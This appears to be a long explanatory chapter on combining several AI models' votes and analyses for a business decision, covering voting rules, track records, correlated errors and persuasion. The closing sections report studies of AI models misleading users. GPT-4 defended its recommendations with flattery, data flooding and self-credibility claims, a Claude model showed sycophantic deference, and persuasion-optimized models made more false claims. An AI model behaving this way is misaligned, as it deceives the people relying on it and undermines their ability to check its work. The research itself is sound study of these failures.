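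A team should also make sure that the numbers measure the same thing. For example, averaging the dollar and share results from Gao and Xiao's experiment would suggest that trading volume grew about 0.8% a year, which is wrong for both measures.

### Voting on the reasons or on the conclusion

A recommendation usually rests on several claims, and a team could vote on each claim instead of on the recommendation. The two methods can give opposite results. Suppose the retailer runs a second trial, on tea, and asks three models about it. Everyone agrees that the company should extend the cut only if it raised profit in the trial stores and the other stores would respond the same way.

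| | Did profit rise in the trial stores? | Would other stores respond the same way? | Extend the cut? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | no | no |
| Model 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Although each model's answers are consistent, the majority answers contradict each other. Two of the three models accept the first claim, two accept the second, and two reject the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule can always avoid such contradictions if it lets voters give any consistent set of answers and treats all voters alike and all claims alike.

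Which vote should the retailer follow? Suppose each model has a 70% chance of being right on each claim, each claim is as likely to be true as false, and all the errors are independent. Then the two methods work out like this:

| | Vote on the claims | Vote on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Right when the cut should go ahead | 61% | 49% |
| Right when it should not | 87% | 92% |
| Right overall | 81% | 81% |

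Voting on the conclusion and voting on each claim perform almost equally well overall, but they lead to different mistakes. Voting on the conclusion is more cautious, because a model votes yes only if its analysis supports both claims. A retailer that would lose a lot from a bad rollout might prefer that method, while one more worried about missing a good opportunity might have the models vote on each claim.

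The team needs to make this choice before it sees the answers. Otherwise, a manager who wants the price cut can cite the votes on the claims, one who opposes it can cite the vote on the conclusion, and both can say they followed the majority. The team also has to agree in advance which claims matter and how they combine. If it later decides that a third claim was necessary, the result may reverse again.

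A team that trusts its accuracy figures can calculate the probability that both claims are true instead of using either vote. Each claim won 2–1, so each is 70% likely to be true. Although each is probably true, the chance that both are is only 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%.

### How a model earns its weight

All of this needs accuracy figures, which have to come from a *track record*, a source's scored results on past questions whose answers became known. For yes-or-no answers the score can be the share that were right. If the models give probabilities, the usual measure is the *Brier score*, the average of

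(probability given − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't.

Suppose two models both forecast that each of ten price cuts will raise profit, and seven do. The first model gave each cut a 90% chance, so its score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. The second gave each a 70% chance, so its score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Both were right about seven cuts, but the first was overconfident and scored the same as a model that answered 50% every time.

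That benchmark of 0.25 is harder to beat than it looks. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models for probabilities on questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. The models could not search the web. On 94 questions whose answers became known after all the models' training data ended, every model scored worse than the benchmark, as did their plain average (0.313) and their median (0.343).

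Douven also used a statistical model to learn weights from 160 older questions. On the 94 new ones, the weighted forecast scored 0.241, much better than the plain average but only slightly better than answering 50% every time. It beat the plain average on 46 of the 94 questions, so the gain came from a minority of questions on which it did much better. This is some evidence that learned weights help, but it is less encouraging because the forecasts themselves were not good.

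### How many questions it takes

Luck dominates short records. To tell a model that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 70% of the time, a team needs about 290 scored questions for each. The calculation uses two standard conventions: a 5% risk of declaring a difference between equally good models, and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (80% *power*). Together they require a true difference of about 2.8 times its standard error:

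- standard error = √((0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ n) = √(0.37 ÷ n)
- setting 0.10 = 2.8 × √(0.37 ÷ n) gives n = 0.37 × 784 ≈ 290

This treats the two models' results as separate samples. Giving both models the same questions reduces the number needed only if they tend to miss the same ones. Douven found 94 questions too few to rank models reliably and recommends a similar figure, at least 200 to 300.

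Bigger differences take far fewer questions to detect. Telling 90% accuracy from 60% takes about 29 questions for each model. This helps a panel of three, because only a large gap would overturn the majority.

The winner of a comparison also looks better than it is. If ten models are all 75% accurate and a team tests each on 50 questions, the best of them will score about 84% on average, by luck alone. A team that picks the top model should therefore estimate its accuracy on fresh questions. Very short records can also produce absurd weights. The formula gives a model with ten right answers out of ten an infinite weight, so it is sensible to add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to every record. Ten out of ten then becomes eleven out of twelve, with a weight of 2.40.

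A retailer that runs two price trials a month would need twelve years to collect 290 results, and its models would be replaced long before then. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash three weeks after Gemini 3.6 Flash, according to an Ars Technica report relayed in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

A company can get around this by keeping a file of old questions and running every new model on it, which might take an afternoon. But the model may have already seen the answers. In Douven's study, the models were 5 to 26 percentage points more accurate on questions settled before their training data ended. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked second on the original set of 208 questions but ninth on the 94 that no model could have seen. Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B rose from fourteenth to sixth. A company's own past trials are safer test material, as long as it never published the results and the model can't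 find them in the company's files, but few companies have 290 of them.

### A public track record

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, does this kind of scoring in public. Its *FutureEval* (2026) project ranks major models on a fixed prompt, holds a tournament every four months for forecasting programs (*bots*) that outside developers build on top of AI models, and has professional human forecasters answer some of the same questions. The bots forecast events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have learned the outcomes in training.

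The main comparison is between a team of ten professionals and the ten best bots. For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of b ÷ p, where b is the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome and p is the probability the professionals gave to it. If the professionals gave an event an 80% chance, the bots gave it 72% and it happened, the bots score 100 × ln(0.72 ÷ 0.80), or about −10.5. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well.

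*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bot team averaged −0.26 per question against the professionals, roughly the gap between forecasts of 80% and 79.8%. The bots had scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. The summer gap is far too small to show that the professionals were better (p = 0.935). Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

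For a team choosing between models, the bots' results against each other are more useful. In the spring tournament, 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions, about the number needed to tell 80% accuracy from 70%, but Metaculus could not clearly separate any of the top ten. Their average scores ran from 13.2 to 18.9, on a scale that compares each bot with the rest of the field, and the margins of error overlapped. These bots probably differ by much less than ten percentage points of accuracy, which is too small a difference to detect with 297 questions.

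The tournament's combined forecasts also got worse when weak forecasters counted equally. In the summer, the top ten bots together scored −0.26 against the professionals, while Wilson found that all 274 bots together scored −12.08. In the spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51, teams of two to ten scored around −2, and larger teams did worse as weaker bots joined. A few good models seem to be enough, and a company gains little by buying access to a tenth model.

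Metaculus chooses its ten bots by their scores on questions that the professionals don't answer. This addresses the lucky-winner problem, because a bot that qualified by luck is no more likely than the others to be lucky again on the questions the professionals do answer. A company could copy this by using half of its old questions to pick a model and the other half to estimate that model's accuracy.

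A track record applies to the whole setup, including the prompt and reasoning setting, and not just to the model. Metaculus tested eight models at a standard and a higher reasoning setting, and all eight scored better at the higher one. GPT-5.1's average score rose from 4.56 to 11.32. Metaculus's own bots all use one simple prompt, and the best of them came 18th out of 173, behind bots with more elaborate research and forecasting steps. A retailer that read about GPT-5.1's higher score but used the standard setting to save money could not count on getting that score.

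Public scoring is also slow. The spring tournament closed to forecasts in mid-April, and *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), which analyzes the results, was published on September 2. Developers could switch to newer models during the season, so a bot's score may combine the results of several models. The tournament also asks questions that a bot can research from public sources, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Skill at those questions may carry over to a coffee trial in 20 stores, but the tournament doesn't test whether a model would notice that a rival had closed.

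## How errors shared between models weaken their agreement

The formulas in the previous section assume independent errors. Votes carry less information when models make *shared errors*, meaning that they are wrong on the same questions more often than they would be if their errors were independent. Even models from different companies can share errors.

### Why models from different companies err together

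Much of the text that developers use to train language models comes from the same public websites, books and code. If most writing on a subject repeats a mistake, several models can pick it up separately. Most developers also use the same basic network design and adjust their models in similar ways, by rewarding answers that human raters or automatic checks approve.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, took pairs of models that had both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong option. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, they matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

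Pairs of models from the same company matched more often, by about seven percentage points on the larger leaderboard and two on the smaller. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A team that replaces two mediocre models with two excellent ones should therefore see fewer errors, but the models may share more of those that remain. Kim and colleagues did not vary the training data or methods, so they could not measure how much each contributes.

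Some questions also lead different models to the same wrong answer. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) looked at six graduate-level science questions on which four models from different companies agreed on an answer that the grader marked wrong. Two of the answers were right but in a different format from the answer key. In the other four, the models had all followed the same convention or shortcut. On a chemistry question, for example, they all gave an energy per mole, as textbooks usually do, when the key gave it per gram.

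### The effective number of votes

An analyst can measure shared errors by scoring each model 1 for each wrong answer and 0 for each right one, then calculating the correlation between two models' scores on the same questions. A correlation of 0 means that one model's error makes the other's no more likely, and a correlation of 1 means that the two are wrong on exactly the same questions.

For a panel of k models whose errors have an average correlation of r, the *effective number of votes* is how many independent votes would carry as much information:

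effective number of votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

The formula gives the number of independent models whose share of wrong votes would vary from question to question as much as that of the correlated models. If v is the variance of one model's scores, the variance of the average score is v ÷ n for n independent models and v(1 + (k − 1)r) ÷ k for k correlated ones. The formula comes from setting these two variances equal and solving for n.

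Nine models whose errors have an average correlation of 0.391 count as 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation hardly helps, because the effective number of votes can never exceed 1 ÷ 0.391, or 2.56.

| Average error correlation | 3 models | 5 models | 9 models | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.391 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
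| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

### A panel of nine judges

The figure of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair. Kohli counted the most common human label as correct, and the models matched it on 64% to 72% of the pairs.

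The nine models' majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs, almost the same as the best single model (71.8%). Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs; if their errors were independent, the expected number would be fewer than one.

When all nine agreed, which happened on 319 pairs, they were right 90.9% of the time. When they disagreed, the majority was right 63.1% of the time. Unanimity was a useful sign, then, but a much weaker one than nine independent votes would give, which would be right more than 99.9% of the time. It was worth about as much as agreement between two independent judges. Two such judges, each 67.5% accurate (the panel's average) and equally likely to pick either wrong label, would be right in this share of the cases where they agreed:

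0.675² ÷ (0.675² + 2 × 0.1625²) ≈ 90%

Neither a unanimous vote nor a split vote guaranteed that any of the nine models was right. All nine mislabeled 51 pairs, choosing the same wrong label for 29 of them and splitting between the two wrong labels on the other 22.

Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since people also disagreed a lot on most of the 51 pairs. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on pairs where at least 80% of people chose the same label.

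Kohli then tried to close the gap with other voting rules. Giving more weight to more accurate models raised accuracy from 72.0% to 72.2%. A standard method that estimates each judge's reliability from the votes alone lowered it to 70.7%. Kohli repeated the test on two more sets of language questions and on a task of choosing the better of two chatbot answers. At best, these two methods closed 11% of the gap between the majority vote and the accuracy expected from independent judges. Another method, which uses the correlations to set the weights, closed 21% on one task but did worse than the majority vote on another.

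On all three extra tasks, the best single model beat the majority vote, by 84.2% to 77.7%, 91.2% to 88.7% and 95.5% to 92.7%. A team would need the models' track records to know which one was best. Giving some judges more weight than others does little good when most of them have made the same mistake.

Choosing models from different companies reduced shared errors only slightly. The average correlation between two models' errors was about 0.44 when they came from the same company and 0.39 when they came from different companies. The most similar pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60, and one of the least similar was Gemini and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, at 0.16. A team can't tell from the brand names which pairs err alike, so it has to score the models on the same past questions. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation slightly, to 0.46.

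A more diverse panel can also be a less accurate one. The chance that two models are both wrong depends on their error rates, p₁ and p₂, as well as on the correlation:

chance both are wrong = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose a team has two models that are each wrong on 20% of questions, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Both models are then wrong on 9.8% of questions. Replacing one with a model that is wrong 25% of the time, but whose errors have a correlation of 0.26 with the remaining model's, lowers that only slightly, to 9.5%.

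Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open models on true and false claims. They estimated each model's judgement from its internal activity instead of its written answer. With one estimation method, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly.

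### When every model is wrong

The *all-wrong rate* is the share of questions on which every model in a panel is wrong. Chen (2026) points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that this rate limits the accuracy of any method that picks one of the models' answers, whether by vote, a manager's choice or another AI model's verdict. If every model is wrong on 5% of questions, no such method can be right on more than 95%. To do better, someone has to produce an answer that none of the models gave.

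Chen also proves that correlations between pairs of models can't reveal this rate. Take three models that are each wrong half the time, with zero correlation between every pair. For any two of them, both are wrong on a quarter of the questions. That still leaves several possibilities for all three, as these patterns over eight questions show:

| Questions with 0, 1, 2 and 3 models wrong | All-wrong rate | Highest possible accuracy | Accuracy of majority vote |
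|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 6, 0 | 0 | 100% | 25% |
| 1, 3, 3, 1 (independent errors) | 1/8 | 87.5% | 50% |
| 0, 6, 0, 2 | 1/4 | 75% | 75% |

A team that looked only at error rates and pairwise correlations could not tell these panels apart. Down the table, one of the last two columns rises as the other falls. In the top row, some model always has the right answer, but on six of the eight questions it is outnumbered two to one. In the bottom row, the majority vote does as well as any selection method could. A low all-wrong rate means a correct answer is usually available, but the team still needs a way to recognize it.

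Chen's tests suggest that it is hard to tell which model is right. On 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), all 67 models were wrong. The best model was right on 83.6%, so choosing a correct answer whenever any model gave one could have raised accuracy by about 11 percentage points. But on a separate, mixed set of questions, Chen tried four automatic methods for deciding which of 15 models to trust. None did meaningfully better than always using the best model, and some did worse.

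The all-wrong rate also depends on whether the questions come with answer options. When Chen gave 52 models 130 graduate science questions in multiple-choice form, no question was missed by every model. Chen then removed the options from 79 of those questions and gave them to 18 models, and 10 questions (12.7%) were missed by all 18. With four options and dozens of models, some model will probably pick the right option by luck. An organization that asks for a written analysis gives its models no options to guess from, so its all-wrong rate is probably higher than multiple-choice tests suggest.

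In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option questions on Colombian law. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

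The majority vote was less accurate than Gemini because the models made the same mistakes. The worst model was right only 57.7% of the time, but the panel's average accuracy was 75%, and 15 independent models with that average would produce a correct majority about 98% of the time.

Manrique and colleagues also examined the five questions that every model missed. One depended on a government resolution that the models had not received, two had ambiguous answers or answers that legal scholars dispute, and the correct options on the other two were "both" and "none". The missing resolution is probably the most relevant case for companies, which often give every model the same files. If the retailer's sales data doesn't include the rival's closure, every model that relies on it could make the same error, whichever company built the model.

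### Business advice

Most of this evidence comes from questions with an answer key. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) used questions closer to those managers ask. They had models choose between two strategies in seven common business dilemmas and varied the company's circumstances. Whatever the circumstances, the models mostly preferred standing out from competitors over selling a standard product, using AI to assist workers over replacing them, and long-term over short-term goals.

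*Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the tests used 15,000 simulations and seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok. In many cases the preference persisted when the researchers reworded the prompt or asked for pros and cons. They attribute it to training data that presents words like "augmentation" positively and words like "commoditization" negatively.

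The dilemmas have no answer key, so the study can't give an error rate. Long-term goals may well be the better choice for most companies. But if the right choice depends on the company and the models' choice mostly doesn't, their agreement is weak evidence of what any particular company should choose. A team can test whether its models' recommendation depends on the facts by changing them. The retailer could give its models a version of the trial in which coffee sales rose only 2%. If they still recommend extending the cut, their recommendation probably doesn't depend much on the trial.

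In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) recorded daily buy and sell calls from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks between February and November 2026. When all three models made a call on the same stock, all three calls were "buy" about 97% of the time in calm markets, and nearly as often after the market had fallen. Their error correlation was 0.96, so the three models were equivalent to 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.96), or 1.03, independent votes. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% Zhang calculates for independent models.

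Models that nearly always give the same answer are right or wrong together, so a correlation that high is almost inevitable. The record also covers only one market over nine months. It is still a good example of unanimity that carries little information, because the models would have recommended buying almost any stock on the list.

### Why agreement works better in mathematics

Liu's study reached a much more favourable conclusion about agreement between models. One model wrote 12 candidate solutions to each problem, and Liu compared ways of choosing among them. In *cross-model consensus*, models from different companies solved the problem separately, and Liu chose the candidate whose answer matched the largest number of their answers.

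On 30 problems from a US mathematics competition, consensus chose a correct solution 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for a majority vote among the 12 candidates and 30.0% when the original model scored its own candidates. Consensus beat self-scoring on all seven benchmarks. On four of them, Liu also tested AI models trained specifically to check solutions, and consensus did at least as well as each of those models.

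Liu's results differ from Kohli's partly because the studies used different comparisons. Kohli compared a panel with its best member, as did Manrique and colleagues, while Liu compared a panel with repeated answers from one model and with checking by a single model. Liu acknowledges that voting doesn't beat the strongest member when the models differ greatly in ability. In Liu's coding test, for instance, consensus was right on 90.9% of problems and the best member on 93.3%.

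Chen found that on a hard set of questions, the majority vote of three models was on average 10 points less accurate than the best of the three. But Chen also found that three different models of similar ability beat three answers from the best single model by an average of 2.7 points.

Error correlation explains why different models beat repeated runs, but not why Liu's panel did better than Kohli's. In Liu's tests, the average error correlation was 0.68 between repeated answers from one model and 0.47 between models from different companies. Four answers are equivalent to 1.3 independent votes at a correlation of 0.68 and 1.7 at 0.47. Kohli's panel had a lower correlation, 0.391, so Liu's was, if anything, slightly less independent.

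How much shared errors weaken agreement depends on the type of question. The correlation counts two models as wrong together even when their wrong answers differ. A mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers, so models that fail on the same problem often still disagree, and two correct answers can win a vote of four if the two wrong answers differ. Suppose four models are all wrong on the same 10% of questions, and each independently has a 50% chance of giving the most common wrong answer. All four will agree on that answer for only 10% × 0.5⁴, or about 0.6% of questions. If the questions were yes-or-no, each would have only one wrong answer, and the models would agree on it for the full 10%.

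Liu's results fit this explanation. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, a unanimous panel of four was right 99.5% of the time. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, it was right 70.2% of the time. On graduate science questions it was right 76.9% of the time, but the panel was unanimous on only 26 questions, and the six errors counted include the two correct answers that the grader misread.

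"Should we extend the price cut?" is a yes-or-no question with only one wrong answer, so the retailer can expect wrong analyses to agree. Asking each model to estimate the change in annual profit would make a match more informative. Even then, two models might match because they used the same method. Gao and Xiao's agents, for example, all measured trading volume in dollars.

### What to infer from unanimity and from dissent

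In Kohli's test, the error rate was about 9% when the judges agreed and 37% when they didn't. A team that can check only a few questions should therefore usually start with the ones its models disagree on.

Turning unanimity into a probability is harder. The 93% calculated earlier for a 3–0 vote applies to three models that are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions and make independent errors. If the correlation between each pair is 0.4 instead, the models will be unanimous on 62.2% of questions, but the accuracy of those unanimous answers depends on the all-wrong rate, which could be anywhere from 4.8% to 17.4%:

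- lowest all-wrong rate: (62.2 − 4.8) ÷ 62.2 = 92% right
- highest all-wrong rate: (62.2 − 17.4) ÷ 62.2 = 72% right

To get a rough figure in between, a team can replace the vote margin in the previous section's odds formula with the effective number of votes. Three models with a correlation of 0.4 count as 1.67 effective votes, and 2.33 to the power of 1.67 gives odds of about 4 to 1, or 80%. This is only a guess at the missing information. A record of how often the panel's unanimous answers were right is much better, but it needs to be fairly long. Even if a panel's last 30 unanimous answers were all right, its true error rate when unanimous could easily be 5%, and a rate of 10% would be only slightly too high to be plausible.

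Gorbett and colleagues suggest a way to detect shared errors without knowing the correct answer. An analyst asks each model about a claim and, separately, about its opposite. If two models both accept that a price cut would raise profit and also that it would not, they share an error, because the two claims can't both be true. Passing this check doesn't show that the models are right, since a model that accepts a false claim and rejects its opposite also passes.

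Dissent matters more when the dissenting model usually errs differently from the others. Suppose that all three of the retailer's models are right 70% of the time and that C's errors are independent of the other two. How far the managers should trust A and B against C then depends on the correlation between A's and B's errors:

- at 0, A and B are right 70% of the time when C disagrees with them
- at 0.6, they are right 55% of the time
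- at 1, they are right 50% of the time, because they amount to a single vote

With a correlation of 0.6, C would need to be only 74% accurate for its answer to be as likely to be correct as theirs, instead of the 84.5% needed when all the errors are independent.

A model can also disagree with the others because it makes more mistakes, or different ones. In Zhang's record, 27.5% of DeepSeek's calls were "sell", against 8.5% for Gemini and 1.8% for Claude, so DeepSeek was the most likely of the three to disagree with the others. But when Zhang used those calls to decide when to sell stocks, the results were not clearly better than selling at random on the same dates.

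The most useful record is therefore how often a model was right when it disagreed with the rest. If C's model was right on 12 of the 20 yes-or-no questions where it disagreed with the others, the managers have some reason to favour C over A and B, although a record that short could easily be luck.

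## How presentation sways human and AI judges

Few teams have a record of how often each model was right when it disagreed with the others. Without one, the retailer's managers will probably read all three analyses and follow the one they find most convincing. This works only if the most convincing analysis is usually correct.

A manager who can't check the sales data has to go by signs of quality, such as how confident an analysis sounds, how smoothly it reads, how long it is and how many figures it contains. Psychologists studied this habit long before AI. The elaboration likelihood model, summarized in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), holds that people weigh the arguments in a message when they are motivated and able to, and otherwise rely on cues such as the credibility of the source.

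These cues were never perfect, but they used to take effort to produce. A human analyst who wrote a dozen pages with charts had probably spent days with the data, and so had a fair chance of noticing that a rival had closed. A model can write a dozen pages in minutes without examining the data closely, so the managers can learn little from the length of A and B about the work behind them.

Training on human approval can make the problem worse, because raters who can't check an answer may approve it for looking good. The model then learns to make its answers convincing as well as correct.

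### More claims, but less accurate ones

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured what makes a model persuasive. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 models, and then rated their agreement again. The statements covered 707 issues, and the researchers had told each model which position to argue for. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

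The researchers also gave the models different strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the person's moral values. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some of the psychological strategies did worse than that basic instruction. On average, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

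The claims themselves were often wrong. The researchers used an AI model with web search to rate 466,769 of them, and professional fact-checkers rated a sample to confirm that the method worked. About 81% of the claims were accurate overall, but the share tended to fall when persuasion rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o used the facts-and-evidence strategy, 62% of its claims were accurate, against 78% with other strategies. Changes in how the models were trained or used showed a similar pattern:

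| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Open models: send the reply that a second model predicts will persuade most | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Open models: train on past conversations that persuaded people | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |

The second row is the closest to training on human approval. The researchers trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds, then used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidate replies. Picking for persuasion produced more false claims, even though nobody asked for them. The method in the third row improved accuracy but didn't make the models more persuasive.

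In the most persuasive set-ups, models made 22.1 claims per conversation and 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0%. That is roughly 6.6 false claims per conversation instead of 0.9. The false claims themselves don't seem to persuade people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, a model trying to produce a lot of claims includes weaker ones.

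People seem to be bad at noticing inaccurate claims. In later experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with the feeling of having learned a lot as accurate ones were. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion, compared with only 75% for the number of accurate claims.

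All of this concerns politics, where most of the questions have no correct answer. Someone who changed their mind after hearing mostly true facts may have been right to do so. The retailer's managers also know their business and have money at stake, which might make them harder to sway.

A written report may also be less persuasive than a conversation. In the 2025 experiments, talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it wrote, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. The effects also fade. About 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and in the 2026 experiments an effect of 12.9 points shrank to 1.9 after five to ten months. But managers usually decide within days of reading an analysis, and they can reread it just before they vote.

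### Persuasion towards right and wrong answers

Quiz questions show more directly whether persuasion helps, because each has a correct answer. In the main experiment of *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people answered ten two-option questions and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid to persuade. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer.

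People working alone got 70.2% right. They got 82.4% right when Claude argued for the right answer and 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. The human persuaders also moved people in both directions, but less far.

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, found the same pattern in a decision closer to business. Participants chose between two fund providers that tracked the same index but charged different fees. One provider always left the investor with more money, though this was hard to see. A chatbot running GPT-5 mini promoted one provider, chosen at random.

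The last column of the table shows how often a persuader must be right for people to do as well with it as without it. That rate is the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss.

| Persuader and task | Effect on accuracy when arguing for the right answer | Effect when arguing for the wrong answer | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, quiz | +12.2 points | −15.1 points | 55% |
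| Paid people, quiz | +7.8 | −7.8 | 50% |
| DeepSeek v3, follow-up quiz | +8.3 | −17.5 | 68% |
| GPT-5 mini, choice of fund | +23.6 | −29.3 | 55% |

A model that is right 80% of the time is above all of these thresholds, so its persuasion helps, as the richer interface described earlier did. When two models disagree, however, the more persuasive one may be right only about half the time. At 50%, Claude's persuasion would have lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points. This is only a rough guide to the retailer's problem, because nobody in these experiments heard both sides.

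People learned to resist Claude's arguments. Claude started about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders in how often people gave the answer it argued for, and this lead shrank by about one point with each further question. The decline came mainly from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. Once people had recognized one bad argument, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time instead of 72.6%. A manager who reads only one report on one price trial doesn't get this practice.

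The evidence that confident wording persuades is weaker than the evidence that volume does. Liu and colleagues found that Claude used more words like "completely" and "totally" than people did, and that this could account for about 1.5 points of its roughly eight-point lead. But in the 2026 political experiments, the models used fewer such words than the human persuaders and were still more persuasive.

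### Whether models persuade better than people

Hölbling and colleagues pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference between models and people. The average effect was 0.02 standard deviations, a tenth of what researchers conventionally call a small effect. Results varied a lot from study to study, and they had too few studies to say which factor was responsible.

Their search ended in May 2025, and many of the models were already old by then. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven used single messages instead of conversations. The newer evidence favors the models. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters who had researched the issues in advance, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. Greubel and colleagues also tested financial advisers, who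 narrowed the gap with the chatbot but did not close it.

This comparison is of limited use to the retailer because all three of its analyses come from models. Its managers need to know whether presentation could lead them to choose the wrong one. Even a model no more persuasive than a good human analyst could mislead them.

### Arguing with the model

A manager who doubts an analysis might ask the model to defend it. In *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, Walsh describes how Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues studied 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants who tried to check GPT-4's work. The consultants had to recommend which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and sorted GPT-4's persuasive tactics into types.

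GPT-4 tended to defend its original recommendation, more intensely as the consultants pushed harder. At first it added statistics that supported its conclusion. If a consultant persisted, it apologized, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept the conclusion. After further questions it combined these tactics with claims about its own credibility. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that GPT-4 flooded users with data and analyses they had not asked for. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, counts 244 consultants, perhaps because only 72 of them tried to check the output.

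The study covers one business case and one model, which is now old. The categories depend on the researchers' judgement. The researchers also didn't randomly assign consultants to challenge GPT-4 or accept its answer, so those who pushed hardest may have been the ones who had received the worst answers. A model should also defend a correct answer, so we can't tell from a count of its tactics how often it misled anyone.

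Not all newer models behave this way. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, had models decide 15 appeal cases on which the real judges had split. They then gave each model an argument, written by GPT-5.1, for the side it had rejected. In one version, the argument came as a reply to the model's own decision. In the other, the model was given the case and the argument with no sign that it had already decided.

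| Model | Changed its decision when the argument came as a reply | Changed it when the argument came afresh |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 11% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, larger thinking budget | 10% | 7% |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 46% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger thinking budget | 55% | 11% |

GPT-5.1 and Gemini mostly kept their positions, while Claude changed its position in more than half of the trials. But the same kind of argument rarely swayed Claude when presented fresh, so Claude was probably deferring to the user more than responding to the argument. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with the user that models can develop in training. The cases have no agreed answer, so neither keeping nor changing a position counts as an error.

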